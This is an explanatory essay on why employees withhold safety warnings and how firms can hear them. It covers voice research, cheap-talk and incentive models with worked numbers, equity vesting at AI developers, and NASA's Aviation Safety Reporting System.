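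Larsen describes the five beliefs in plain terms:

- The boss devised the current way of working and will take any suggestion as a personal criticism.
- It is unsafe to speak without solid data and a complete solution.
- Raising a problem in front of the boss's own superiors is insubordinate.
- Raising it in front of people from outside the group embarrasses the boss.
- Speaking up damages a career.

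The belief that employees need solid data before speaking up is the most troublesome for safety. Ines has one hot pack and doesn't know whether the weld or a sensor caused the reading. If she waits until she can prove the fault and propose a repair, she may not finish until after the launch. The beliefs about embarrassing the boss would also keep her quiet at the launch meeting, where everyone who could delay the launch is present.

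An employee who follows these rules may not feel frightened. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that reluctance can feel like "a sense of inappropriateness". Staff may therefore answer truthfully that they are not afraid to speak when a manager asks. She might learn more by asking for the oddest reading anyone saw that week, because staff can answer that question with an incomplete observation.

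Researchers disagree about whether a firm can change these beliefs. Detert and Edmondson proposed that people learn them early, from parents, teachers and coaches. *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) supports that view. Glassenberg tried to strengthen or weaken the beliefs by prompting people to feel anger or fear, but the beliefs remained generally stable. He also found, in four organisations, that teammates' beliefs were no more alike than those of other employees, which suggests that the workplace has little influence on them.

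However, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues studied 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations and found that teams and organisations do share such beliefs. Their results were also consistent with a manager's openness affecting the team's beliefs, and those beliefs affecting people's motives for silence. Knoll's sample covers many more organisations, so it is better suited to detecting differences between them. But Knoll and colleagues knew of no study that had followed the beliefs over time, and without one it's hard to tell whether a manager changed her team's beliefs or the team already held them when she arrived.

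### Why a better ward may report more errors

Edmondson came to the subject through a study of drug errors in hospitals. Medical investigators measured the error rates, and she assessed how well the nursing teams worked together. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reports that, across eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. She had expected better-led units to have fewer errors.

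She concluded that a detected error rate depends at least on the errors people make and their willingness to report them. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and a nurse who had made a mistake recalled, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. These differences appeared within a single hospital, so a hospital-wide average could have hidden them.

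Counts of reports can therefore mislead. Suppose staff on ward A make 20 drug errors in a month and report 80% of them, or 16, while staff on ward B make 40 and report 20%, or eight. A hospital director who compared the reports would praise ward B, although its patients face twice as many errors. If ward B then got a better manager and its staff began to report 60% of their 40 errors, its count would rise from eight to 24 while the care stayed the same.

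The same ambiguity arises when a firm opens a hotline and receives more safety concerns the next year. To interpret the increase, managers need a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak, such as an inspector's check of a random sample of battery packs. They also shouldn't assume that more reports are good news. Edmondson's reading is plausible, but the counts alone can't confirm it. She studied only eight units, and some of the better-rated ones may really have made more errors, perhaps because their patients needed more complicated treatment.

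### Psychological safety and what it predicts

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) gave researchers a way to measure, in other workplaces, the kind of openness found in the better wards. Edmondson defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. Among 51 work teams at a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety also showed more learning behaviour. A team's confidence in its own ability did not predict this behaviour after she controlled for psychological safety.

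Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from cohesiveness, because a close-knit team may suppress disagreement to preserve its harmony. Psychological safety also doesn't require constant cheerfulness or low standards. In HR Magazine, she treats it and standards as separate dimensions, and warns that a team with high standards and little psychological safety will be anxious about speaking up. Ines's team could insist on a strict temperature limit and still welcome a report that a pack had exceeded it.

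She cites a study of several US manufacturing and service companies in which Enno Siemsen and his colleagues found that psychological safety helped people speak up when they lacked confidence in what they knew. Someone with proof of a defect may speak up in almost any team. Ines has only one strange reading, but a firm is likely to need her warning most at this early stage, while she is still unsure.

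Edmondson writes that hundreds of studies have since found positive correlations between psychological safety and results such as error reporting and performance. It is often unclear which causes which. Staff may report more because they feel safe, or they may feel safe because managers dealt well with their earlier reports. A successful team may also find criticism easier to bear. When an employee rates both his manager and his own silence on the same questionnaire, a bad week can affect both ratings. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can estimate such a correlation more precisely, but it can't correct these problems if the studies share them.

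Experiments are rarer. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found, through one laboratory experiment and two surveys, that a sense of powerlessness contributes to silence. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up* reports that the effect was much weaker among people who considered their supervisor open to input. Laboratories have trouble recreating the stakes of a real job. Glassenberg gave participants written scenarios to test whether their beliefs predicted speaking up. He found no effect and concluded that he had measured their willingness to help instead.

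Reducing fear also may not lead to more warnings. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* treats voice and silence as separate behaviours that relate differently to psychological safety and to people's sense of having an impact. If that is right, a manager could make Ines feel safe, and Ines might still say nothing because she sees no point in speaking up. The evidence supports reducing fear as part of a remedy, but it gives little reason to expect a workshop on psychological safety to delay a dangerous launch.

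### Why managers soften bad news

After Ines voices a warning, people who had no part in discovering the problem still have to pass it on. In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the general reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect". Milliken and colleagues, who review this research, attribute the reluctance to the discomfort of being the one who brings the news. A supervisor may dread telling the director about the weld even if he had nothing to do with it.

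Hierarchy seems to make the reluctance stronger. Several studies in the same review found that subordinates play down negative information when they report to superiors. They appear to do so most when they hope for promotion or distrust their boss, although the evidence on this is inconsistent. Ambition can therefore make a manager a worse source of bad news just as he becomes more influential. He may also shade a report to get the decision he wants, or soften it without that aim by choosing a gentler word.

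This softening differs from uncertainty absorption, which happens even when nobody minds delivering the news. The two are hard to tell apart in a firm's files. When Ines's supervisor wrote "minor thermal variation", he may have wanted to save the director's time or to avoid an unpleasant conversation.

Edmondson uses Nokia, the Finnish phone maker that lost its lead in smartphones after Apple entered the market, as one example of the harm done when people don't speak up. Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, studied the company's decline between 2005 and 2010 by interviewing top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. They found that top managers feared competitors and shareholders, while middle managers feared their superiors and colleagues.

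The two fears reinforced each other. Top managers pressed for faster results without fully explaining how serious the outside threat was. Middle managers, afraid of the reaction, shared less bad news about what the company's technology could do. Top managers then became too optimistic about that technology and demanded more of it. On this account, top managers were frightened too, so telling middle managers to be braver would have addressed only part of the problem.

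The interviewees were looking back on a famous failure, and managers may find it easier to admit they were afraid to speak than that they were wrong about the iPhone. Nokia also had problems that candour alone might not have solved, such as an ageing operating system. The study is more convincing about how fear can distort information between levels of the firm than about whether fear made Nokia lose the market.

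### How much gets through

Small losses at each level can add up to a large one. Suppose a warning must pass through four managers to reach the board, and each manager passes on 80% of the warnings he receives. About 41% of warnings (0.8⁴) would then reach the board. Removing one level would raise the figure to 51%. Keeping all four levels but persuading each manager to pass on 90% would raise it to 66%.

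This calculation assumes independence, meaning that a manager's chance of passing on a warning doesn't depend on what it says or on what the other managers would do with it. Real managers have the same bosses and bonus schemes, hear the same stories at work, and tend to balk at the same kinds of news. Suppose that half of all warnings are easy to deliver and every manager passes them on, while half are unwelcome and each manager passes them on with probability 0.6. The first manager still forwards 80% of what he receives. Overall, 56% of warnings now reach the board, up from 41%, but only 13% of the unwelcome ones do. A board that looked only at the total would think its managers fairly candid, and would rarely hear that a launch had to stop.

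Shared beliefs also reduce the value of having several witnesses, so a firm can't assume that somebody will mention a problem just because many people know about it. If five engineers know about the hot pack and each has an independent 30% chance of speaking, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them will. If all five base their decision on the same story about a lost promotion, they may all speak or all keep quiet, and the chance could be as low as 30%. This is a realistic worry because 26 interviewees said that their colleagues were uneasy too.

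Warnings can also weaken as managers pass them up. Suppose Ines puts the risk of a serious battery fire in the new model at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If each of three managers halves the odds before passing them on, the reported risk falls to about 11%, then 6%, then 3%. Each manager may feel he has only slightly toned down an anxious engineer's estimate, but the director hears a figure less than a sixth of the original.

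The independence assumption here is that each manager halves the odds regardless of the figure he receives or what the others have done. But a manager who knows that the estimate has already come down may leave it alone. Another may raise it because he has seen the test data, or cut it much further to get below a limit at which the firm would have to delay the launch.

A director who suspects softening can't correct for it unless she knows which managers did it and by how much. Multiplying the odds by eight recovers Ines's estimate if all three managers softened it. If only one did, the director would receive 11%, multiply odds of 1 to 8 by eight, and conclude that the chance of a fire was 50%. It would be simpler to have the managers forward Ines's own estimate along with their comments.

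## Incentives to report and to listen

Forwarding Ines's own estimate helps only if she offers one and the director believes it. Economists model both problems by assuming that people weigh what they gain against what they lose. This simplifies how people behave, but it makes it easier to see which change in a firm would lead someone to report a concern they would otherwise keep quiet about, or make a report credible.

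### One employee's choice

In the simplest model, Ines reports pack 17 if

qB > rL

where q is the chance that her report changes the decision, B is the value of that change to her, r is the chance of retaliation, and L is what retaliation would cost her. Suppose q is 0.05, B is 100, r is 0.1 and L is 80. She cares more about preventing a fire than about her career, since B is larger than L. But her expected gain is 5 and her expected loss is 8, so she stays silent.

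| What the firm changes | Expected gain (qB) | Expected loss (rL) | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.1 × 80 = 8 | stays silent |
| It halves the chance of retaliation | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.05 × 80 = 4 | reports |
| It doubles the chance that a report matters | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.1 × 80 = 8 | reports |
| It halves both chances | 0.025 × 100 = 2.5 | 0.05 × 80 = 4 | stays silent |

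The last row could describe a hotline that an outside contractor runs. Ines is safer reporting there than to her supervisor, but the contractor has no say over the launch, so her report is less likely to matter.

Both accounts of lost concerns fit the inequality. Protection against retaliation lowers r, while Luhmann's decision premises mostly affect q. A rule that a hot pack blocks the launch raises q even if nobody's pay or protection changes. But employees have to guess both numbers, often from stories they hear at work. If the true chance of retaliation is 0.05 and Ines believes it is 0.1, the firm could change her mind by showing her what happened to the last few people who reported concerns.

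B covers only what the change is worth to Ines. If preventing the fire is worth 10,000 to everyone the fire might hurt, her report has an expected value of 500 to them, but she alone bears the expected loss of 8. So even people who judge the odds perfectly will report less than the public would want. A whistleblower reward would raise B, and an exit agreement that penalises criticism would raise L.

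### Why a manager discounts the safety engineer

The director will hear Tomas, the battery-safety engineer, but may not believe him, because everyone expects a safety engineer to exaggerate. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's action when the two want somewhat different things. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because sending one does not in itself make the sender worse off and the receiver can't check it.

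Suppose the severity of a hazard, m, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Tomas knows m, and the director chooses a response, y, on the same scale. The director wants the response to match the severity, so his loss is (y − m)². Tomas wants the response to exceed the severity by b, so his loss is (y − m − b)².

If the director believed whatever number Tomas gave, Tomas would report the true severity plus b. The director would expect this and subtract b, and Tomas would then have a reason to add more. So exact numbers can't be credible, but vaguer messages can. Suppose Tomas says "minor" when severity is below some boundary x and "serious" when it is above. If the director hears "minor", he knows only that severity is between 0 and x, so his best response is the average, x/2. If he hears "serious", his best response is (1 + x)/2.

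Tomas will use the two words honestly only if, at the boundary itself, he has no preference between them. His ideal response there is x + b, and because his losses are squared, he is indifferent when that ideal lies exactly halfway between the two responses:

x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = 1/4 + x/2

x = 1/2 − 2b

If b is 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the director's responses are 0.15 and 0.65. At a severity of 0.3, Tomas would like a response of 0.4, which is halfway between them. If the problem is milder, he prefers the response to "minor", and if it is worse, he prefers the response to "serious", so he has no reason to lie.

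If b is 1/4 or more, the boundary falls to zero or below. Tomas would then call almost everything serious, so the director would learn nothing from the word and would choose 0.5 whatever Tomas said.

Even with the milder bias, where b is 0.1, hazards of 0.35 and 0.95 get the same word and the same response of 0.65, which is far too strong for the first and too weak for the second. Tomas can't fix this by adding a third word, such as "catastrophic", because if it produced a stronger response, he would also use it for hazards that weren't catastrophic. Halving b to 0.05 makes three credible levels possible, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. The top level is still the widest, so his words remain least precise about the worst hazards.

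Tomas would gain from being believed, even though he is the one with the bias. In the two-word case, his average loss is about 0.041. If he could commit to reporting the exact severity, and the director acted on it, his loss would fall to 0.01. A safety engineer who exaggerates to get a stronger response this month may give up much more later.

Safety staff are not the only possible source of the problem, because the listener can be biased too. Lecture slides from Columbia University work through the same quadratic case with a biased listener. If Tomas wants exactly the right response and the director wants one smaller by b, the boundary is again 1/2 − 2b. Only the gap between the responses they want matters, so an accurate engineer is as hard for a complacent director to believe as an alarmist engineer would be for an unbiased one. A launch bonus for the director can widen the gap even if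 Tomas behaves the same way.

Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof, but the theorem still holds, and anyone can check the two-word case by hand. A more practical limitation is that the model also allows the director to ignore everything Tomas says. Tomas then has no reason to choose his words carefully, and the director has no reason to start listening. Two firms with the same bias could therefore develop quite different habits.

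Engineers can make their warnings more credible by showing evidence. The economist Navin Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. If Tomas cuts pack 17 open and shows the director a cracked weld, his reputation hardly matters. He has no such evidence for a vague early worry, but the firm could still record his severity ratings and compare them with later tests. Exaggerating would then hurt his credibility, and a director who had seen his record would know how much to discount his warnings. Without that record, the director will discount an honest engineer's warnings because his predecessors exaggerated.

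### When acting on a report exposes the reporter

A director who believes every report and acts on it at once can still discourage people from reporting. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel study a principal who uses a monitor's reports to decide when to intervene against a misbehaving agent. Nobody can verify the reports, and the agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes. In the battery firm, the principal could be the board, the monitor could be Ines, and the agent could be a supervisor who has been skipping tests.

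Suppose the board inspects the laboratory after every report and at no other time. When inspectors arrive, the supervisor knows that Ines has reported him. If his threat works, he never has to carry it out, because she stays silent and nobody inspects. The board then receives no complaints and may conclude that the laboratory has no problems.

Now suppose the board also inspects in 20% of the months in which nobody reports. If Ines reports in one month out of ten, inspectors will come 28 times in 100 months, and only ten of those visits will follow a report. After any one visit, the supervisor can be only about 36% sure that she reported him. If he punishes her after every visit, he will usually be punishing her for a report she didn't make. He may lose a good engineer, and she has less reason to keep quiet, since silence no longer protects her from punishment.

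Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who responds too readily to information shuts down communication. The board can obscure whether anyone reported by inspecting without a report or by sometimes not acting on one. A tax office could perhaps ignore an occasional tip, but a firm that may be selling dangerous batteries can hardly ignore a credible report to protect its source. It would have to rely on the extra inspections, which nearly triple the total in this example. Inspectors may also find hazards that nobody reported.

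The protection is also weaker in small teams and for specific warnings. If the inspectors ask for pack 17, random visits in earlier months won't hide who told them about it. They would do better to ask for a dozen packs, including 17.

A board that waits until several people report the same supervisor may learn little from the number of reports if the punishment is large. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a boss who may abuse subordinates. In the model, a large punishment for the boss makes each victim more willing to report when she expects others to do so. The reports then depend partly on what people expect of each other, and can become almost uninformative about what happened. One remedy the paper derives is a smaller punishment. The model concerns abuse, where a report accuses somebody of a crime, so it applies best to concerns that could end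 a manager's career. A report about a hot battery pack may accuse nobody, and a firm can keep it that way by separating the repair from the question of blame.

### Agreeing with the boss

Some bonuses reward employees for telling a manager what he already thinks, even when he wants the truth. In Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), this happens because firms use subjective evaluations to make employees work hard. In the model, as described in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss needs to estimate some number, and an employee can investigate it. The more effort she puts in, the more accurate her answer is. The boss also has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, he can judge her work only by how close her answer is to his.

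Suppose Ines measures a peak of 68°C, but she has heard the director say that these packs never get much above 45°C. She doesn't know his exact estimate and guesses that it is about 50°C. If her bonus depends on how close she comes to his estimate, she does best by reporting about 50°C. The director wanted an independent check, but he gets back a version of his own opinion and may become more confident in it. He has done nothing that seems dishonest to him, but Ines knows that she reported a lower temperature than she measured.

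The distortion depends on Ines having some idea of what the director thinks. A director who wants an honest estimate should therefore not share his own until she has given him hers in writing. This costs no money, but it is harder than it sounds in a small firm. Later evidence also helps. If a laboratory will measure the temperature again next month, the firm can reward Ines for how close her estimate is to the laboratory's result, so the director's opinion no longer affects her reward.

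Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, even though they then make less effort. Ewerhart and Schmitz dispute this trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*. They show that under a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker will both make the effort and report truthfully. The trade-off may therefore come from crude contracts rather than from incentive pay as such. Prendergast's warning seems more relevant to a firm that relies on annual reviews and a manager's overall impression.

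### What a launch bonus does to careful work

Bonuses can also do damage when everyone gives an honest opinion. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the tasks. An employer can easily tell whether a product launched on time, but not how carefully someone checked it, because a check that finds nothing looks much the same whether someone did it well or badly.

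Suppose Ines's supervisor can spend an extra hour either preparing the launch or going back over odd test results. He takes some pride in thorough work and values an hour of checking at $20. An hour on the launch is worth $15 to him, so he checks. The firm then offers a bonus for launching on time, which adds $10 to the value of each hour he spends on the launch. An hour on the launch is now worth $25 to him, so he works on that instead. He may put off the test results every week without ever deciding that safety matters less.

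An employee will keep both meeting deadlines and checking only if an extra hour on each is worth about the same to him. The firm could pay for checking as well, but paying by the number of checks gives him a reason to choose quick ones. If the firm can't measure care at all, the best bonus for meeting deadlines may be small or zero. This is the model's least obvious result, since firms usually respond to missed deadlines by offering a bigger bonus for meeting them.

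The firm could also give the checks to someone like Tomas, who gets no launch bonus and so has no bonus to gain by taking time from them to meet the deadline. But the director still gets the bonus, and their interests may now differ enough for the cheap-talk problem to return.

### Equity and vesting at AI developers

Companies that train the most capable AI models pay many of their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or options to buy shares at a fixed price. This equity usually vests, meaning that employees earn it by staying, and some firms set an initial period, or cliff, before any of it vests. A new employee who loses her job before then leaves with no equity, so she has an unusually large amount to lose.

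OpenAI told staff in December 2025 that it would end its vesting cliff, the period new employees must work before they receive any equity. It had already cut the period from the industry's usual 12 months to six in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change that summer. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any equity. The company probably had ambitious projects in mind rather than dissent, but the change also protects new employees who dissent.

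Removing a six-month vesting cliff protects only a small part of a new employee's equity. Suppose a researcher receives $1.6 million of shares that vest evenly over four years, and loses her job after five months. With the cliff, she forfeits all of it. Without the cliff, she keeps about $167,000 and forfeits $1.43 million, so her loss is about a tenth smaller. Part of that $1.43 million was pay for work she will no longer do, and another employer might offer as much. But a new employer will grant shares at today's price, so it can't easily replace a grant that has multiplied in value since she received it.

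Anthropic's rising share price increased what its employees could lose if the firm retaliated against them for reporting a concern. The company priced its public offering at $83 a share in November 2026. The Standard's *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, with an average exercise price of $2.91. About $73 billion of those gains had vested and about $46 billion had not. If a rise in the share price makes an employee's potential loss ten times as large, the firm has to cut the chance of retaliation to a tenth of its previous level to keep the expected loss the same.

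Vesting terms differ between grants. The company's chief financial officer received options in 2024, with a quarter vesting after one year and the rest monthly over the next three, according to the prospectus as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Most of the restricted stock units (promises of shares) require four years of service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. They also carried a condition tied to the offering's registration taking effect, which gave their holders a reason to want the listing to go smoothly.

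An employee normally keeps her vested shares if she leaves, so they add little to L, but she loses money if a delayed launch lowers the share price. A 2% fall would cost someone with $10 million in shares $200,000. That possible loss reduces B, the value to her of getting the launch delayed. But a serious accident could lower the price much more, so someone who can't sell soon has a reason to prevent one. According to The Standard, Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell a tenth of their shares when trading opened and another 35% once the company had published its 2026 results, which leaves at least 55% exposed to price changes for longer.

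Employees who have already sold some of their stock may even be bolder about raising concerns, since a researcher with a few million dollars in the bank can afford to lose her job. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* describes an offer in April 2026 that let selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sell stock, for a total of about $4.66 billion. According to the article, the filing doesn't show how the equity is distributed, so outsiders can't tell how many employees have already cashed out millions and how many still have nearly all their equity left to vest.

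Rules on selling shares can also affect what managers tell their staff. After the first two opportunities to sell, most Anthropic employees must schedule sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days before a scheduled sale. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that these rules are partly meant to let executives discuss sensitive information more openly, because employees can't rush to trade on it. If executives do share more about the company's plans, staff will be better able to see when a plan is dangerous, but it isn't certain that they will share more.

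How the listener is paid matters as much as how the reporter is paid. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose financially disinterested trustees have the authority to elect directors who will form a majority of the board. In the cheap-talk model, this should bring the interests of a safety researcher and the people she has to convince closer together, if her message reaches the board.

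There is less evidence about launch deadlines. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote when he resigned in February 2026 that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", and the letter doesn't establish that anyone shortened a test to meet a deadline. AI firms do publish measures of output. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That figure alone doesn't show that Anthropic ties pay or promotion to code output, but if a firm did, the multitask model would predict that its engineers would spend less time reading the code.

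### Duty, identity and the price of speaking

One objection to all these models is that people report dangers because they think they ought to, or because they see themselves as the sort of engineer who would. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for four months and that, by his account, his equity would have started to vest after six. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he left Anthropic with none, which a model in which people simply protect their pay would not have predicted.

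Duty adds a term, D, to the inequality: the satisfaction Ines gets from having spoken up, whatever happens next. She now reports when qB + D > rL. In the original example, any D above 3 is enough. Unlike qB, D doesn't shrink when she thinks the launch will go ahead anyway, so duty can explain why some people report when they expect nothing to change. But a large D could explain any report after the fact. The idea is testable only if it makes a prediction, such as that people with a strong sense of duty respond less than others when a firm changes the risk of retaliation.

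Coxon's resignation can't settle the question, because a very large B would also explain it. He has written that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone who believes that would give up a great deal for a small chance of changing the outcome, even if he cared only about results. Mills also notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably after their stock had vested. If so, money may have influenced when they left, even if they left for reasons of conscience. News reports would not cover colleagues who shared their worries but stayed for the equity.

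Giving up the equity made Coxon easier to believe. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation, which counters the suspicion that talk of dangerous AI is a form of advertising. Talk that costs the speaker nothing is weak evidence of sincerity, but Coxon's resignation cost him a lot of money. However, by the time a firm learns from a resignation that an employee was sincere, it has already lost the employee.

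Duty can also keep people quiet. An engineer may feel loyal to her team, or believe that safety depends on the firm's success. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing ahead. Someone who believes that a worse company will win if hers slows down will see delay as harmful. Protecting her from retaliation won't make her report a doubt, because she isn't worried about herself.

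## Confidential reporting systems and what they achieve

In a confidential reporting system, whoever receives a report may learn the reporter's name but promises not to pass it on, while in an anonymous system nobody learns the name. Firms and regulators set up both kinds so that people can report dangers at less risk to themselves. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which is confidential, has run since 1976 and has a long public record.

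### A near miss that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance on the approach to Dulles airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots about the near miss, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines. The earlier crew was willing to report its mistake, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

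The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to be wary of it, because the FAA can also fine them and suspend their certificates. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's admission that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which employs aviation researchers but cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. Most reports come from pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and other aviation workers, but anyone may send one.

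### What the reporter gains

The reporter's name appears on a strip at the top of the form. An analyst may phone her to clear up a detail. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify her or the other people involved, and NASA destroys the original report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

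The stamped strip can also protect her from a penalty. The FAA may learn of her mistake from another source and record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her certificate if she can use the strip to prove that she reported the event to NASA within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years.

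Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the FAA will find out, and a suspension would cost her $20,000. Filing a report with NASA takes about half an hour and would spare her the suspension. Unlike Ines, who faced an expected loss if she reported, the pilot saves an expected $1,000, even if her report never leads to a repair. The report can't expose her, since the FAA has promised not to ask for it and NASA won't hand it over.

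The waiver rewards only people who may have broken a rule. A mechanic who reports a confusing line in a manual gets only the satisfaction of helping. The waiver also limits only the FAA's penalties, whereas Ines worries about her colleagues and her boss. A battery firm could also remove names from reports, but it could offer a comparable reward only if it would otherwise punish the mistake.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) does not protect reports of accidents or crimes. NASA asks people not to submit such reports and, if it receives one, passes it on without removing the reporter's name.

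### From a report to a repair

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can tell a misprinted chart from a tired pilot's slip. They group reports about the same event. If they find a fixable hazard, they send an alert, without names, to an organisation with the authority to fix it. They issue bulletins for urgent hazards and notices for lesser ones, and raise some of both in a monthly call with the FAA.

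The ASRS can't order anyone to act on its notices, but some recipients do. In 2023 it sent Los Angeles airport a notice about confusing pavement markings. An airport representative replied that the area met the standards, but that staff would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another notice led an FAA office to find that two charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait.

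The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had taken in over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, 13 of them about airports. Analysts may have good reason not to issue an alert, since several reports may describe one event and many describe a lapse that leaves nothing to repair. Some of these still go into a public database that researchers and airlines can search. But thorough analysis takes staff. When Linda Connell directed the system, she told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997, and only a fifth of reports went through full processing.

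Most ASRS reports now reach NASA through airlines' own reporting programmes. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, sent to the White House budget office in 2025, estimates that airlines forward 107,100 of the 126,000 reports the ASRS receives each year. The growth in volume may therefore come as much from airlines connecting their systems as from pilots becoming more candid. Running the ASRS costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

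NASA credits the ASRS with contributing to crew resource management, which trains crews to question one another, and to the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical stages of a flight. It also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Aircraft, training and navigation all improved over the same fifty years, so a fall in accidents wouldn't show how much the system contributed. The enlarged X is more modest evidence, but a reader can trace how the notice led to the new marking.

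### Honest mistakes and reckless ones

The FAA's waiver is one version of what safety specialists call just culture, the rule that an organisation doesn't punish honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness. A former vice president of air traffic services says in a newsletter from GAJSC (2025), an aviation safety committee, that this approach encouraged controllers and technicians to admit unintentional errors. Full immunity would encourage more reports, but it would also let a pilot who flew drunk escape punishment by filing one. Airlines' own programmes also offer only limited immunity, as the lawyer Tyler Conklin explains.

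It is easy to see that misreading a sensor is an honest mistake and inventing a reading is not. A harder case is a technician who skips the thirty-minute cooling period between charging tests because the schedule leaves no time for it and everyone on his shift does the same. He would fail the FAA's test because he did it deliberately, although he may never have thought it was dangerous. If the firm punishes him, it will stop hearing about shortcuts, including those its own schedule causes. If it excuses him, the next technician can blame the schedule for something worse.

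The psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether a comparable colleague in the same position would have done the same thing. If the whole shift skips the cooling period, the firm should probably look at the schedule before the technician. But the test makes a dangerous habit easier to excuse as it spreads. The supervisor who wrote the schedule also shouldn't apply the test, since he benefits if the technician is blamed.

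The line is harder to draw when luck determines the outcome. If two crews misread the same clearance and only one scrapes a hillside, that crew can't get the waiver, though the other can. The FAA has a practical reason for this, since investigators will learn of the accident anyway and need to know who was flying. A firm has less excuse for letting the outcome decide. After a fire, hindsight bias will make the technician's shortcut look more reckless than it did at the time. To counter this, the firm could have someone judge his conduct from a description that leaves out the fire.

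The five-year condition also gives some pilots less reason to report. A pilot whose honest mistake went on record last year can't use the waiver for another one this year. The FAA may reasonably doubt her competence by then, but if she keeps making the same mistake, she may have found a badly designed procedure.

### Do company hotlines work?

Many companies have a hotline because the law requires or rewards it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to let employees raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. A hotline can also help a convicted company get a lighter sentence. A company therefore benefits from having a hotline even if nobody calls. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then keep those structures separate from their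 daily work.

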